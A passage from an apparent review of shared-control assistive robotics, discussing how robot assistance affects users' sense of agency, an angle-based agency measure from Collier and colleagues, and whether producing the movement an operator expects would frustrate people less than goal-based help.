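Researchers can measure agency by asking people about it, or indirectly through intentional binding, people's tendency to judge the delay between an action and its effect as shorter when they caused the effect themselves. Collier and colleagues asked participants to rate statements such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw." Each participant made five pairs of grasps with the assistance levels hidden, and rated the second grasp after each pair. They did this before using the dial for the recorded attempts.

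As the assistant's share of control rose from 0 to 1, users' sense of agency fell and the hand took a shorter path. Across 120 grasps, agency and path length had a correlation of 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control when their routes were less efficient. This doesn't prove that the trade-off is necessary, because the assistant's share affected both measures and could make them correlate even if neither influenced the other. The 120 grasps also came from only 24 people. In some grasps with a large share of assistance, the path was close to the shortest possible and agency was still above the neutral point.

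The robot in this experiment had a single goal, which was always correct, but agency still fell, so knowing the right goal is not enough to preserve it. But Collier and colleagues cite several studies in which automation increased agency. In one, Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) found that people took credit for improvements due to assistance even when they knew they were being helped.

A robot that could estimate agency during a task could ease off before the person became frustrated. Collier and colleagues propose measuring the angle between the person's command and the movement the robot makes:

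θ_d = atan2(|a_output × a_user|, a_output · a_user)

Suppose a person steers straight ahead while the assistant's command points 60 degrees to the left at the same speed. The arm moves about 14 degrees to the left of the person's command if the assistant's share of control is 0.25, 30 degrees if it is 0.5, and 46 degrees if it is 0.75. In the experiment, larger average angles were associated with lower reported agency. The researchers describe the angle as a measure of the immediate feeling of agency, which the comparator model explains, but they tested it against a questionnaire, which records people's considered judgement. A measure such as intentional binding would have tested it more directly.

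### Would the expected movement frustrate people less?

The comparator model compares the result with what the person expected, whereas the proposed angle compares it with what the person commanded. Collier and colleagues treat expectation and command as the same because they assume that users expect their commands to be carried out. That assumption was reasonable for their participants, who had practised with the arm, but it fails when a user's internal model is wrong.

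An operator might think that pushing the stick forward raises the gripper, when that actually lowers it. To reach a shelf up and to the left, at 45 degrees, they push forward, expecting the gripper to go straight up.

| Assistant | Movement | Angle from the command | Angle from the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the command | Down | 0° | 180° |
| Steers to the goal | Up and left | 135° | 45° |
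| Produces the expected movement | Up | 180° | 0° |

The two measures rank the assistants in opposite orders. If an assistant used the angle from the command to protect the operator's sense of agency, it would obey the command and move the gripper the wrong way. Under the comparator model, producing the movement the operator expects, as dynamics transfer does, should preserve agency best, and obeying should preserve it worst. If frustration comes mainly from lost agency, dynamics transfer should frustrate this operator less than steering to an inferred goal, even when the inferred goal is right.

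This is an inference from the theory, and nobody appears to have tested it. The Lunar Lander questionnaire gives it limited support. Players felt that the game carried out their intended actions more often when software was replacing their commands, but they also landed more often, and no group flew with goal-based help for comparison. The inference is also consistent with early hindsight optimization users' complaints about unexpected movements, and with the loss of agency in the dial experiment, where the goal was never in doubt.

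The first of three reasons for caution is that people can be satisfied with an assistant that makes them feel less in control. In the feeding study, people preferred hindsight optimization to blending even though they felt less in control with it. People could prefer a goal-based assistant because it succeeds more often, despite their weaker sense of agency, particularly if they take some of the credit for its success.

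Operators' expectations also change with experience. Someone who has learned how a goal-based assistant moves can predict its movements, which should then feel less like interference. One early user of hindsight optimization reported something like this, and Brooks and Szafir's augmented-reality display may speed up such learning. Producing the movement the operator expects may therefore help beginners most, but their beliefs are also the least settled and so the hardest for an assistant to estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the assistant produces a movement that the operator neither commanded nor expected.

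Operators have expectations about the outcome as well as the next movement. When the cart approaches a wall, dynamics transfer makes it move as the operator expects until it is too late to stop, while a goal-based assistant produces the outcome they expect. We can't tell from the comparator model alone whether an unexpected movement or an unexpected outcome would bother the operator more.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by swapping two directions on a joystick without telling people, then giving them each kind of assistance in turn. The researchers would need to ask about agency and frustration separately, and to match the assistants' success rates so that people weren't just rating how well they had done. If surprise causes the frustration, goal-based assistance should frustrate people more on the first few attempts, but the difference should disappear as they learn what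 it does. If the difference persists even among people who can predict the assistant's movements, they probably object to something other than surprise, such as not being the one who decides.
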